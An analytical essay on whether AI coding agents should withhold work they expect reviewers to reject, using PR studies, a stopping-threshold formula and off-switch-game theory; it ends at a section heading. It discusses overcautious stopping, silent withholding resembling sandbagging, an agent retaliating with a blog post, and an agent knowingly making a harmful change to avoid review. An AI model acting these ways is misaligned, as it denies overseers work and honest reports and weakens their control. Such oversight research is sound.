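# Should an AI agent predict that its work will be discarded and decline to deliver it?

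## What it means for an agent to expect rejection and stop

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out a task over many steps, reading files, running commands, checking the results and choosing each next step without a person directing it. Somebody usually has to review the finished work and decide whether to use it. Agents produce work faster than people can read it, and a good deal of it ends up unused. An agent could avoid some of that waste if it predicted which work its reader would discard and didn't deliver it. Whether developers should train agents to do this depends as much on the readers as on the agents.

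Suppose a coding agent has written a patch (a small code change) for an open-source project. The patch fixes a bug and passes the project's automated tests. To submit it, the agent would open a pull request, a proposal that the project adopt the change. A maintainer, one of the people, often volunteers, who run the project, would then merge or close it. But the agent has seen from the project's history that maintainers closed the last dozen pull requests from coding agents, most without comment, and it estimates a 90% chance that they would close this one too. Should it open the pull request?

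Coding agents do have work discarded in practice. In *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026) studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents and found that maintainers had merged 71% of them. They then read a sample of 600 rejected pull requests. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of these before they closed. Only 133 failed because of the code itself, for instance because it broke the project's build.

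### Overseers, total rejection and the agent's options

The maintainer in this case is the overseer, the person or body that decides whether to use an agent's work. Review is whatever the overseer does to reach that decision, from reading every line to glancing at the title. Total rejection means the overseer uses nothing from the delivered work. A maintainer who asks for changes to a patch, or who closes the pull request but copies out its new test, has not totally rejected the work. Rejected work may still have salvage value, which is what the overseer gains from it despite rejecting it, such as a usable part or a lesson about which approach fails.

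An agent "expects" rejection only in the sense that it states a high probability when asked how likely the overseer is to totally reject its work. That probability is its rejection forecast.

With the patch finished and the forecast of rejection at 90%, the agent has five options. It can just deliver the patch. It can make a labelled delivery, opening the pull request with the forecast and its reasons at the top so that the maintainer can decide in seconds whether to read on. It can ask the maintainer whether the project wants such a patch at all, which is an example of escalation, or handing a decision or an obstacle to the overseer. It can stop and report briefly that a patch exists, that it is holding the patch back, and why. Or it can stop and send nothing. The last two options are forms of withholding, which means not delivering work that exists or that the agent could finish. Withholding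 is open if the agent discloses it and gives its reasons, and silent otherwise.

Even an agent that nobody has trained on whether to deliver work it expects to be rejected has a policy on it. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) points out that every action an agent takes contains an implicit decision not to escalate, so an agent that always opens the pull request has in effect chosen to deliver.

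*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes something close to labelled delivery. The researchers gave agents six days and a $3,000 budget for model use to answer the central question of an unpublished research paper, and asked that paper's authors to grade the result. At the original deadline, the agents submitted drafts with a completion report, which gave their own reviewing tool's verdict ("Weak Reject") and listed what they would do with more time. The researchers gave them another 24 hours because they wanted to see the best the agents could do, but the papers still fell short. Even so, the completion report let the researchers see that they had a choice about whether to allow more time, which the drafts alone would not have shown.

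### Refusing, abstaining and underperforming

Refusing a harmful request differs from open withholding, which concerns harmless work that nobody seems to want. The Model Spec, in which OpenAI (2025) sets out how its models should behave, includes the example of a user who asks for the steps to build a bomb. The approved reply declines to give them, though the user would presumably have used them, and offers a general account of engineering in safe domains. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the corresponding document for the Claude models, also bases refusal on ethics. It says Claude may act as a conscientious objector when a request seems wrong, even if the request comes from Anthropic. If an agent openly withholds harmless work and its overseer answers "send it anyway", the agent should send it, whereas it should keep refusing to explain how to build a bomb even if the user insists.

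An agent abstains when it lacks something it needs. *Designing for Doubt* (Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes informed abstention, in which the agent blocks its own next action, names the missing condition, and then asks for it, runs one limited check, or hands the matter to a person. In one example, an agent with access to a payroll system is told to give Sarah a bonus, but not which Sarah or how much. The agent has no finished work to withhold, and it stops because of a specific gap, which the paper deliberately distinguishes from the model's general level of confidence. By contrast, an agent that stops because it expects rejection had everything it needed and has finished the work. Its reason for stopping is an estimate of how likely someone else is to reject that work.

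Deliberate underperformance, which AI safety researchers call sandbagging, means doing worse than one can while letting the overseer believe otherwise. An agent that openly withholds a patch does not hide what it could do. Silent withholding is much harder to distinguish from sandbagging, because a maintainer who receives no patch cannot tell whether the agent held one back or failed to write one. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian similarly argue that, without a record of the reason, a competent pause looks identical to a crash from outside. Only open withholding is therefore worth considering as a behavior to train, although training may produce silent withholding by accident.

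### Four hard examples

Suppose first that the patch is correct and the project bans code written by AI. Matplotlib, a Python plotting library, has a rule of this sort, which requires a human in the loop who can demonstrate understanding of any new code. jmason.ie's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces an explanation of the rule by Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer. In February 2026 an account that appeared to belong to an AI agent sent matplotlib a pull request for a minor speed improvement, and Shambaugh closed it. The account replied with a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to a link-blog entry of the same title by Willison (2026). Willison notes some scepticism about how far the agent acted by itself.

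A ban fits the definition of total rejection exactly, and the agent should not send the patch. But the forecast has little to do with why, because an agent that has read the rule ought to obey it even if the maintainers would probably accept the patch. The person who runs the agent is also an overseer, and may want the fix for a private copy of the library or be willing to study the change and submit it under the project's rules. The agent can withhold the patch from the project and still deliver it to that person.

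A failed proof may contain one useful lemma (an intermediate result that stands without the rest). The agent can be nearly certain that a mathematician will reject the proof, but its forecast of total rejection should be low if the mathematician is likely to keep the lemma, because total rejection means that none of the work is used. An agent that confuses rejection of the proof with total rejection will throw the lemma away. In a case reported by Kirgis and colleagues, the authors who graded the agents' two papers rejected both without hesitation, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6, but also marked a few minor findings as relevant to their own research. An agent with a failed proof like this should cut the work down to the lemma, label it as a lemma, and deliver it.

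Suppose a consultant's agent has written a sound report concluding that the client's favourite project will lose money. The client will hate the report and very likely use none of it. Even if the agent predicts this accurately and is open about stopping, stopping would be wrong, because the report is worth most to a client who does not want to read it. Withholding sound work because the overseer will dislike it is a form of sycophancy, which Anthropic asks Claude to avoid, and it is easy to miss because it looks like modesty. A probability of rejection is therefore not enough to act on. The agent also has to give its reasons, because "the figures are weak" and "you will not like the figures" call for opposite responses.

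In the last example, the task proves impossible halfway through. An agent that stops here withholds no finished work, because none is possible. It still owes the overseer a report that the task cannot be done, and that report can be wrong. One of the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues had to design a detector that would warn when the data fed to a certain kind of model had drifted away from what the model was built for. It tried six approaches, abandoned them all within fourteen hours, with about 110 hours left, and then argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, the author who graded the paper, called the inference "a huge leap". The experiment required a paper and gave the agent no way to abstain, which may have pushed it towards claiming that the task was impossible. An agent with permission to stop could have truthfully reported only that six approaches had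 failed.

### Calibration, discrimination and training by reward

Calibration, one of two separate properties that make a forecast good, is agreement between the stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If an agent gives each of ten patches a 70% chance of rejection and overseers reject seven, it is calibrated on those ten. An average can hide poor calibration because overestimates and underestimates can cancel out. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred several models' estimates of their own accuracy from how often the models handed decisions to a human. For GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, the inferred estimate averaged 80%, close to its true accuracy of 78%. But it underestimated its accuracy by 38 percentage points on one set of loan decisions and overestimated it by 27 on one set of judgments about toxic comments.

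Calibration alone is also of little use. If maintainers turn down 29 of every 100 pull requests, an agent that forecasts a 29% chance of rejection every time is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't help it decide which patch to hold back. That requires discrimination, which is how well forecasts separate work that fails from work that succeeds. The usual measure is AUROC (short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", often just AUC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen rejected patch had a higher rejection forecast than a randomly chosen accepted one, with ties counting as half. If three rejected patches had forecasts of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two accepted patches had 0.5 and 0.2, the forecasts order five of the six pairs correctly, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the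 forecasts, so dividing them all by ten would ruin their calibration without changing the AUROC.

*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) shows how misleading accuracy can be. A rule that always predicts "merged" is right 92% of the time because maintainers merge most of the pull requests in the data, but its AUROC is 0.500. The best model, which used only what is visible when the pull request opens, was also right 92% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.676. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.96 for predicting which agent pull requests will take a lot of effort to review, but that score does not carry over to predicting which ones maintainers will reject.

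Testing whether an agent can tell good work from bad also requires some work that was accepted. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents' reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision, and the human graders then rejected both papers. Because the sample contains no accepted paper, we can't tell whether the tool recognised bad papers or rejects everything.

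An agent could learn to stop through reinforcement learning. In this method, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program gives each attempt a score called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the model so that high-scoring attempts become more likely. Suppose accepted work scores 1, and rejected work and stopping both score 0. Delivering then never scores worse than stopping. If rejected work scores −1 instead, a patch with a 90% chance of rejection scores 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 on average. Stopping still scores 0, so training will favour it.

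The reward is the same whatever the overseer's reason for approving the work, so an agent can earn its point by flattering the client as well as by doing good work. It can also avoid the penalty by stopping at anything difficult. Drawing on earlier experiments, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian trace sycophancy to this kind of training, in which human raters tend to prefer confident, finished answers to hedged ones and the reward comes to reflect that preference.

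### The argument in five premises

The argument for training agents to openly withhold their work when they expect all of it to be rejected depends on five premises, and each faces a serious objection.

1. Review is scarce, and doomed work wastes it. Yet an overseer who closes a pull request unread has spent almost nothing on it, and *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review activity at all on 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests, though maintainers may have looked without leaving a trace.

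2. An agent can foresee total rejection. Kirgis and colleagues report from their other tests that current frontier models are still poor at telling their own successes from their failures, and an overseer's decision also depends on things no agent can see.

3. Work that the overseer would totally reject is not worth delivering. But rejection is often no judgment on the work: Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, found that rejections often came from social or process factors such as inactivity, and *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists simple lack of confidence in AI-generated code as a reason of its own.

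4. Training can instil the behaviour without bad side effects. Even a written instruction can overshoot, as Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian discovered when a prompt telling OpenAI's GPT-4o to pause before risky actions cut the number of properly authorised tasks it completed from 19 out of 24 to 1.

5. Overseers can check the behaviour. Withheld work receives no verdict, so a mistaken forecast stays hidden; *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) raises the same worry about journals, where an unaudited AI-only path could silently reject legitimate papers. A release audit, which shows reviewers a random sample of the withheld work, would bring such mistakes to light, at the price of some of the reviewing time that withholding saves.

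## When stopping costs less than delivering

When an agent withholds work that its overseer would have discarded, the overseer saves the time it takes to reject that work. But the overseer has to read the agent's report that it has stopped, and loses any good work the agent held back by mistake. Whether stopping is worthwhile depends heavily on how long a rejection takes, and there is little published evidence on that.

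### What doomed work costs reviewers

Open-source maintainers complain the most. GitHub hosts much of the world's open-source code, and its *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (February 2026) describes how people can now generate a pull request in seconds, while reviewing one takes as much work as it did before. For example, curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying people who reported security flaws after AI-generated reports multiplied, each of which took hours to validate. A maintainer can reject an unwanted feature at a glance but has to take a plausible security report seriously, so hours per report is probably near the top of the range of review times.

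By February GitHub already let maintainers restrict pull requests to a project's collaborators or turn them off altogether. In June it added a milder measure, described in *Limit open pull requests for users without write access* (2026), that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests an outsider can have open in their project at once. Anyone who reaches the cap has to close a pull request, or get one merged, before opening another. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. According to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*, pull requests that an AI agent opens count towards the user's limit. The same post reports that developers merged about 25 million pull requests a month in January 2023 and more than 90 million by June 2026. Those figures count merged pull requests, so they measure growth in overall activity, not in wasted pull requests.

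A cap on open pull requests gives the person who runs an agent a self-interested reason to hold back weak patches. If a project allows three open pull requests, one that will be rejected takes up a third of the allowance until somebody closes it. The agent then has to pick its three best patches, which requires ranking them but not accurately estimating each one's chance of being accepted. The cap doesn't limit an agent that opens one pull request in each of several hundred projects. GitHub was still exploring controls for that in June.

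Godot, a free game engine, went further in a policy announced on 30 June, according to Outlook Respawn's *Godot bans AI generated code with stricter contributor rules* (2026). Godot says that it has few qualified reviewers and that AI-generated contributions have made it impossible to keep ignoring the shortage, as it had for years. The new policy forbids autonomous agents, which the project was already banning automatically, and substantial AI-written code. People with three or fewer merged pull requests will need permission before submitting new features or major restructuring. The project announced these rules before adding them all to its guidelines. In July, Godot's *Pull request rules and guidelines* still had milder rules, which discouraged the use of AI, prohibited contributions made entirely by AI, and required people to disclose any help from it.

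Godot also gives a reason unrelated to volume. Reviewing is tedious, but reviewers feel rewarded when their comments teach a newcomer who may one day become a maintainer. The project argues that this reward disappears when the comments go to a machine. A rejected patch can therefore still benefit the project considerably if it came from a person, but much less if it came from an agent.

Figures in hours are harder to find. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a software company whose chief technology officer had told engineers to double their output with AI. After ten months, output had nearly doubled, and each reviewer was handling about twice as many pull requests. Reviewers seem to have coped by reviewing less closely. A growing share of human reviews were approvals without any comment, and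 automated review came to cover more pull requests than human review did. The company reversed merged changes at about the same rate as before, so this measure showed no damage from the lighter review. The study suggests that when an agent delivers work that will be discarded, the added load may leave reviewers with less attention for each piece, including the good ones, without necessarily lengthening their hours.

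*AI-Assisted Programming Decreases the Productivity of Experienced Developers* (Xu, Medappa and colleagues, 2025) found a similar shift of labour with an older tool. It compared Microsoft-owned open-source projects in languages that GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, officially supported at its 2021 launch with projects in languages it did not. In the supported languages, core developers reviewed 6.5% more code and their own coding activity fell by 19%. That version of Copilot suggested code to a person who was typing, so these figures are not an estimate of what agents do now. In a developer survey, *The Fast and Spurious* (2025), 84.3% of frequent AI users reported no reduction in the time they spent on code review.

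The most quoted number comes from a survey of 1,150 full-time US desk workers by BetterUp, a coaching company, and the Stanford Social Media Lab. It asked about "workslop", AI-generated work that looks finished but doesn't advance the task. BetterUp's *Workslop is the new busywork* reports that 40% had received some in the previous month, at a cost of $186 a month for each affected employee. BetterUp's *The hidden cost of workslop* puts the time lost at 1 hour 56 minutes per incident. These are the workers' own estimates, and they would have spent much of that time even if the sender had not used AI. A BetterUp researcher says in AB magazine's *Stop the workslop* that the difference is only about 20 minutes. The two hours also include time spent cleaning up the work, so some of it was repaired rather than totally rejected.

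There is good evidence that reviewers' time is scarce, but much weaker evidence about how much of it goes to doomed work. None of these studies timed how long a reviewer spends on something before discarding all of it. That time also depends on the reviewer's habits. In *OSS code review, in the era of LLMs*, ezyang, a developer who has spent years helping outside contributions into the machine-learning library PyTorch, describes the worst case as a review that takes effort and leads to nothing. ezyang advises maintainers to close what they don't like with a brief explanation, and to take over a patch that is basically sound but has flaws and let a coding agent finish it. A maintainer who follows this advice spends little time on doomed work, whether or not agents learn to withhold it.

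### The stopping threshold

We can count everything in minutes of the overseer's time. Let V be what the work is worth if the overseer accepts it, s what it is still worth if the overseer rejects it, and r the time it takes to review. Let e be the time it takes to read the agent's report that it has stopped, and g the gain from the overseer's answer to that report, which might, for example, steer the agent towards a patch that the project wants. Let q be the agent's estimate of the probability that the overseer will reject the work.

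If the agent delivers, the overseer gets V with probability 1 − q and s with probability q, and pays r either way. The expected result is (1 − q)V + qs − r. If the agent stops, the result is g − e. Stopping is better when

q > (V − r + e − g) / (V − s)

provided that V is larger than s. The right-hand side is the stopping threshold.

Suppose that a patch would be worth two hours to a project, that reviewing it takes half an hour, and that the agent's stop report takes three minutes to read. With no salvage value and nothing to gain from an answer, the threshold is (120 − 30 + 3)/120 = 0.775. The agent should stop only if it thinks rejection more likely than about three in four. The threshold moves a good deal when the other quantities change:

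| Minutes (V = 120 and e = 3 throughout) | Stopping threshold |
|---|---|
| r = 30, s = 0, g = 0 | 0.775 |
| r = 30, s = 0, g = 20 | 0.61 |
| r = 30, s = 30, g = 0 | above 1, so never stop |
| r = 90, s = 0, g = 0 | 0.275 |
| r = 10, s = 0, g = 0 | 0.94 |

Stopping is more attractive when the overseer would give a useful answer, and less attractive when the rejected work has salvage value. In the third row, the agent should deliver even if it is certain of rejection, because the overseer recovers 30 minutes of value from a 30-minute review, while a stop report takes 3 minutes and produces nothing of value. Stopping can only be right if r + g exceeds s + e, so even an agent that is certain of rejection has to consider whether the overseer would learn something from the failure.

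An overseer who reads that a patch exists can ask for it, and so recover good work that the agent misjudged. That recovery is part of g, and it could easily be worth more than three minutes if the agent's forecasts are sometimes badly wrong. An agent that stops and sends nothing loses this benefit. Silence still seems better under the formula, because it sets both e and g to zero, which lowers the threshold in the first row from 0.775 to 0.75, but that comparison leaves out the value of recovering misjudged work.

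A bigger problem is that r is a single review time, whatever the verdict. Maintainers often spend half an hour on a patch they merge and far less on one they reject. Suppose approval still takes 30 minutes but rejection takes 5. Delivering then saves 90 minutes with probability 1 − q and loses 5 with probability q, and the threshold rises from 0.775 to 93/95, or about 0.98.

This matters for the coding agent that expected a 90% chance of rejection because maintainers had closed its predecessors' pull requests, most without comment. If rejection takes half an hour, delivering the patch loses the project 18 minutes on average and stopping loses it 3, so the agent should stop. If rejection takes 5 minutes, delivering gains the project 4.5 minutes on average, so the agent should send the patch if the project's rules allow it. The silent closures that make the agent so confident of rejection also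 suggest that rejecting a patch takes little time. The case for withholding is stronger when an overseer has to work hard before rejecting the work, as the curl maintainers did with security reports.

### How accurate the forecast has to be

A threshold's usefulness depends on how accurate the agent's forecast is. Suppose an agent writes 100 patches with the values in the first row of the table, and 60 of them would be discarded. Each time the agent withholds one of those 60, the overseer reads a 3-minute report instead of doing a 30-minute review and gains 27 minutes. When it withholds a good patch, the overseer still saves those 27 minutes but loses 120 minutes of value, for a net loss of 93. Withholding one good patch therefore cancels the gain from correctly withholding more than three others.

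Suppose the agent correctly withholds half of the doomed patches. Those 30 decisions save the overseer 810 minutes. If the agent also withholds 40% of the good patches, those 16 mistakes lose 1,488 minutes, leaving the overseer 678 minutes worse off than if the agent had delivered everything. If it withholds only 5% of the good patches, the two mistakes lose 186 minutes and the overseer gains 624 overall. The agent breaks even when it withholds about 22% of the good patches. At that point, 77.5% of all the patches it withholds are doomed, which matches the stopping threshold for a single patch.

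An agent that sorted patches into two groups, withhold and deliver, would have an AUROC of 0.55 in the losing case and 0.725 in the winning one. These scores are not benchmarks for other agents, because AUROC summarises the whole ordering, while the result depends on the agent's cutoff for withholding. An agent with a modest AUROC could still do some good by withholding only the few patches it is most certain will be discarded.

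The benefit of withholding also depends on the share of patches that are doomed. Suppose that only 29 of the 100 are, the proportion that maintainers left unmerged in Ehsani and colleagues' data. The better of the two agents, which catches half of the doomed patches and withholds 5% of the good ones, now saves the overseer about 390 minutes and loses about 330. The net gain falls from more than ten hours to about one, even though the agent is just as able to tell good patches from bad. Withholding helps most where most patches are worthless, so a developer who tuned an agent on such a project could do harm by deploying it on one where fewer are.

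### When a mistake takes effect without review

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju derive a related rule for an agent that makes a prediction and then either implements it or escalates to a human. A correct action costs nothing, a wrong one has an error cost, and escalation has a labour cost, which they assume is smaller. The agent should escalate when its chance of being wrong exceeds the labour cost divided by the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as escalating, that threshold is 25%.

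That is far more cautious than stopping at a 77.5% chance of rejection, because a wrong action does damage, whereas a rejected patch wastes a review. Escalation also leads to a human making the decision properly, whereas a stop report may lead to nothing. The escalation rule is a special case of the stopping formula. If the review cost is zero, wrong work leaves the overseer with V minus the error cost, and escalation yields V minus the labour cost, the formula reduces to labour cost divided by error cost. An agent that uses a threshold from research on escalation to decide when to withhold reviewed work will stop much too often.

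DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove two theorems about their rule. First, if an agent's probabilities are perfectly calibrated, this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost. Second, if an agent always overestimates or always underestimates its chance of being right by the same amount, expected cost rises with the size of the error. This is because adding a constant to every estimate has the same effect as moving the threshold by that constant, and moving it further from the best threshold increases expected cost.

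An agent that adds ten percentage points to every rejection forecast will start stopping when the true chance of rejection is 67.5% instead of 77.5%. If a patch has a 70% chance of rejection, delivering it is worth 6 minutes on average and stopping loses 3, so stopping by mistake is 9 minutes worse. With a bias of 40 points, the agent would start stopping at a true chance of 37.5%, where each mistake loses 48 minutes. Small biases therefore do little harm unless a lot of work falls close to the threshold.

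The theorem covers only a constant bias, which a developer could correct by subtracting it. But a model can be underconfident on one kind of task and overconfident on another, as the GPT-5-mini results showed, and no single correction fixes both. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju also note that their model treats both costs as known and fixed, although in practice the cost of human review may be uncertain or vary with context. The stopping formula has the same weakness, since an agent rarely knows how busy a maintainer is.

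### If review were free

A well-known result from AI safety research suggests the opposite. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot is considering an action, and its goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure how much the human would value the action. It can act immediately without consulting the human, propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or switch itself off, which yields zero. For a coding agent, these options correspond to merging its own patch, submitting the patch for review, and withholding it.

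"The Off-Switch Game" proves that if the human judges rationally, allowing the action exactly when it does her good, then proposing the action is never worse than taking it without asking or switching off. Proposing is strictly better if the robot thinks the action might help and might harm. Switching off has a value of zero. If the human approves the proposal, the action must be good for her, so the result is above zero. If she refuses, the result is zero, the same as if the robot had never proposed anything. On this model, an agent should never withhold work just because it expects rejection, however certain it is.

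*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells an example by Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. An assistant called Rob is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it outright is worth 10 on average. Asking first is worth 18 on average, because there is a 60% chance that Alice would like the hotel, and its average value to her would then be 30.

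Now suppose that asking takes up Alice's time or irritates her, which lowers its value by 10. Asking is then worth only 8, and Rob should book the hotel without asking. Suppose instead that the range is −60 to 40, so Rob expects her to dislike the hotel. Asking would be worth 8 if it didn't bother Alice, since there is a 40% chance of an average gain of 20. Subtracting 10 makes it worth −2, and Rob should drop the idea without mentioning it. The same burden on the overseer leads an agent to act without asking if it expects the overseer to like the result, and to stop if it doesn't.

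The original game assumes that asking is free, and this assumption fails. The human gets the same payoff from an action she approves as from one the robot takes by itself, so the attention she gives to approving it doesn't reduce her payoff. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, relaxed this assumption and two others. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, credit them with showing that free feedback is necessary for the main results. The stopping formula is consistent with this. When review and the stop report are free, and there is no salvage value and no answer to gain, the threshold is V/V, or 1, which no forecast can exceed.

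Freedman and Gleave worried mostly about agents that act without asking. In their example, a household robot that requests permission before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate would be safe but practically useless, so the best robot sometimes goes ahead without asking. A coding agent that cannot merge its own patches doesn't have this option, so time-consuming review can only be a reason for it to stop. But if an agent can both withhold work and act alone, training it to save its overseer's time may also teach it to skip review when it feels confident. A developer who wants the agent to save time without skipping review should remove its ability to act alone.

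The theorem also depends on the overseer having good judgment, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues recognised. They give the example of a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where it would be irresponsible to show the toddler a big red off switch. When they modelled a human who makes occasional mistakes, they found that a robot which expects its action to be harmful may do best to switch itself off.

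When review takes no time, delivering work can be worse than stopping only if the overseer might approve bad work. Wrongly rejecting good work leaves the result at zero, the same as stopping. Suppose that a patch, if approved, has a 90% chance of doing 100 minutes of damage and a 10% chance of saving 50 minutes, and that the overseer gets one verdict in ten wrong. Submitting the patch loses 4.5 minutes on average, so the agent should hold it back even though review takes no time. Overworked reviewers who approve work without comment, like those whom He and colleagues observed, could put an agent in this position.

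Neth shows that a small chance of error can make acting without asking the better choice. If Rob is 90% sure that Alice will like the hotel, with its possible values to her spread evenly from −10 to 90, booking outright is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5. Booking without asking becomes better if there is a chance of about 1.2% that Alice's answer doesn't reflect what she really wants, or if asking itself loses more than half a unit of value. A confident agent gains so little by asking that almost any difficulty in doing so outweighs the gain.

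Carey (2017) raised a more basic objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. Designers want a system to accept correction even when its own program contains errors, and an argument that starts from the agent's probabilities offers little protection when those probabilities are wrong. The stopping formula has the same weakness, because an agent with a badly mistaken forecast will conclude that staying quiet helps its overseer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves warned designers that an overconfident agent is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective.

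In the original game, the human knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues dropped that assumption but kept the human rational and attached no penalty to review. In their example, an agent has code for deleting files and knows which version of the operating system the code suits, but only the human knows which version is running. If the agent always waits for permission, the pair's expected payoff is at most 1. If it runs the older code at once and asks only about the newer code, which can crash the computer, their expected payoff is 1.75. Garber and colleagues also show that always deferring becomes optimal again if the agent can pass on everything it has observed. This supports giving reasons along with the work, because an overseer who knows what the agent knows can decide for both of them.

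Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, combines private knowledge with a penalty for asking. A coding agent proposes to restructure a company's login system, then discovers that the change would expose a hidden flaw and cause login failures. Going ahead has a payoff of −840 if the flaw exists and 430 if it doesn't, and asking reduces the payoff by 100. The agent's supervisor, a chief executive who cannot read code, puts the chance of a flaw at 30%, which gives the change an average payoff of 49, and would approve it even if the agent asked. The agent foresees this, so it avoids the penalty by not asking and makes a change that it knows is harmful.

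The failure disappears if the executive treats a request for review as a sign that something is wrong. In that case, asking is worthwhile if there is more than about a 12% chance that login failures matter to this executive as much as the figure of −840 implies. The value of a stop report also depends on how the overseer reads it. If overseers skim such reports or routinely reply "send it anyway", g is close to zero and the agent might as well deliver.

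The agent in Tong's example is also nearly certain that its work will be accepted, so its rejection forecast would be far below any stopping threshold. Under the formula, it would deliver the work, because the formula assumes that accepted work is worth V. An agent that has learned to speak up only when it expects rejection would not mention the flaw.

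## What a rejection says about the work

Research on coding agents suggests that overseers sometimes reject good work and that bad work can contain something useful, although it also shows that much rejected work is poor. This gives reason to doubt the argument for withholding, which assumes that work an overseer would totally reject is not worth delivering.

### How consistently maintainers judge patches

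An experiment published in March 2026 compared maintainers' decisions with those of an automated grader. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source projects that scores each patch by running tests. Four active maintainers from three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches, most of which had passed the tests. They either accepted each patch or requested changes. They were not told whether a person or an AI had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style.

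The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this, the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, the maintainers' scores were still on average about 24 percentage points below the automated grader's. The maintainers would have declined roughly half of the AI patches that passed the tests. Some of the declined patches had untidy code, some broke other parts of the project, and some did not fix the problem.

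An agent therefore can't infer from passing tests that a maintainer will accept its patch. But these results don't show how often maintainers would discard a patch entirely, because a maintainer who requests changes hasn't rejected the whole patch. The agents also couldn't revise their work after feedback, as human contributors normally can. The models date from mid-2024 to September 2025, so current agents would probably do better.

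The 68% figure describes human patches, so newer models do not make it obsolete. It is imprecise, since a sample of 47 is compatible with a true rate from about 54% to 80%. It may also overstate how much maintainers disagree, because they judged old patches without their usual automated checks. Still, they rated the human patches as 90% of the way to being mergeable on average, which suggests that many of the refusals were over details on which competent reviewers differ.

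This noise limits how good any rejection forecast can be. Suppose that half of an agent's patches are sound and half are flawed, and that the overseer rejects 32% of the sound ones and 90% of the flawed ones. An agent that always knew which patches were sound could at best forecast 32% for those and 90% for the rest, which would give it an AUROC of about 0.80. A low score may therefore reflect an inconsistent overseer as well as an agent with poor judgment. An agent that gave a flawed patch a 99% chance of rejection would be overconfident here, unless it knew of another obstacle, such as a ban on AI-written code.

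### Why maintainers reject agents' pull requests

Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, looked for the reasons behind 353 rejections in popular projects, excluding pull requests reviewed only by bots. They found clear technical failure, such as failing tests or a reviewer's comment that the change did not work, in 35.7% of cases. Another 31.2% had other causes, including duplication, inactivity and pull requests opened only as tests. The reasons for the remaining 33.1% were unclear.

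Peralta and colleagues correctly conclude that most rejections can't be attributed to an identifiable failure by the agent, but this doesn't mean that most of the rejected work was sound. Technical failures would account for 69% of rejections if every unclear case concealed one, and 53% if the unclear cases resembled the rest. The mix also varied by agent, with technical failure behind 48% of the rejections for OpenAI's Codex and 24% for Cognition's Devin.

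Unexplained rejections are common in other samples. In *On the Use of Agentic Coding*, Watanabe, Li and colleagues (2025) found that 64.1% of 92 rejected pull requests written with Anthropic's Claude Code in early 2025 had been closed without explanation. In *Understanding the Rejection of Fixes Generated by Agentic Pull Requests*, Abujadallah, Arabat and Sayagh (2026) could find no clear reason for 49.3% of 306 rejected bug fixes.

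Some of these "rejections" were not anyone's decision. In 23 of the 306 cases, the agent had crashed, become unreachable or produced faulty output. Another 53 pull requests closed automatically after a period without activity. Devin, for example, closes its own pull requests after a week without activity. A developer who trained an agent on such records would teach it that its work had failed when perhaps nobody had looked at it.

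Maintainers may sometimes reject work without explanation because it is obviously bad, but *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that this is the usual reason. The study covers 1,262 attempts by agents to make software faster. Maintainers rejected 480 of them, giving no reason in 61% of those cases. Acceptance depended heavily on the project's past, ranging from 33% in projects that had merged few earlier pull requests from agents to 84% in those that had merged nearly all of them. Qi and colleagues detected no difference between merged and rejected fixes in the kind of inefficiency they addressed, their tests or their measurements, but merged fixes deleted a larger share of the lines they changed.

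An agent could therefore make fairly accurate forecasts from a project's history while knowing almost nothing about how good its own patch is. The coding agent with the 90% forecast relied on history in this way.

The quality of a patch also affects whether it is merged. In Ehsani and colleagues' larger sample, each additional failed automated check was associated with about 15% lower odds of merging. A rejection is therefore some evidence against a patch, but much weaker evidence if the project rejects nearly everything agents send.

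### Five kinds of rejection

Whether the agent should stop depends on why the overseer would reject the work and whether the agent could discover that reason itself.

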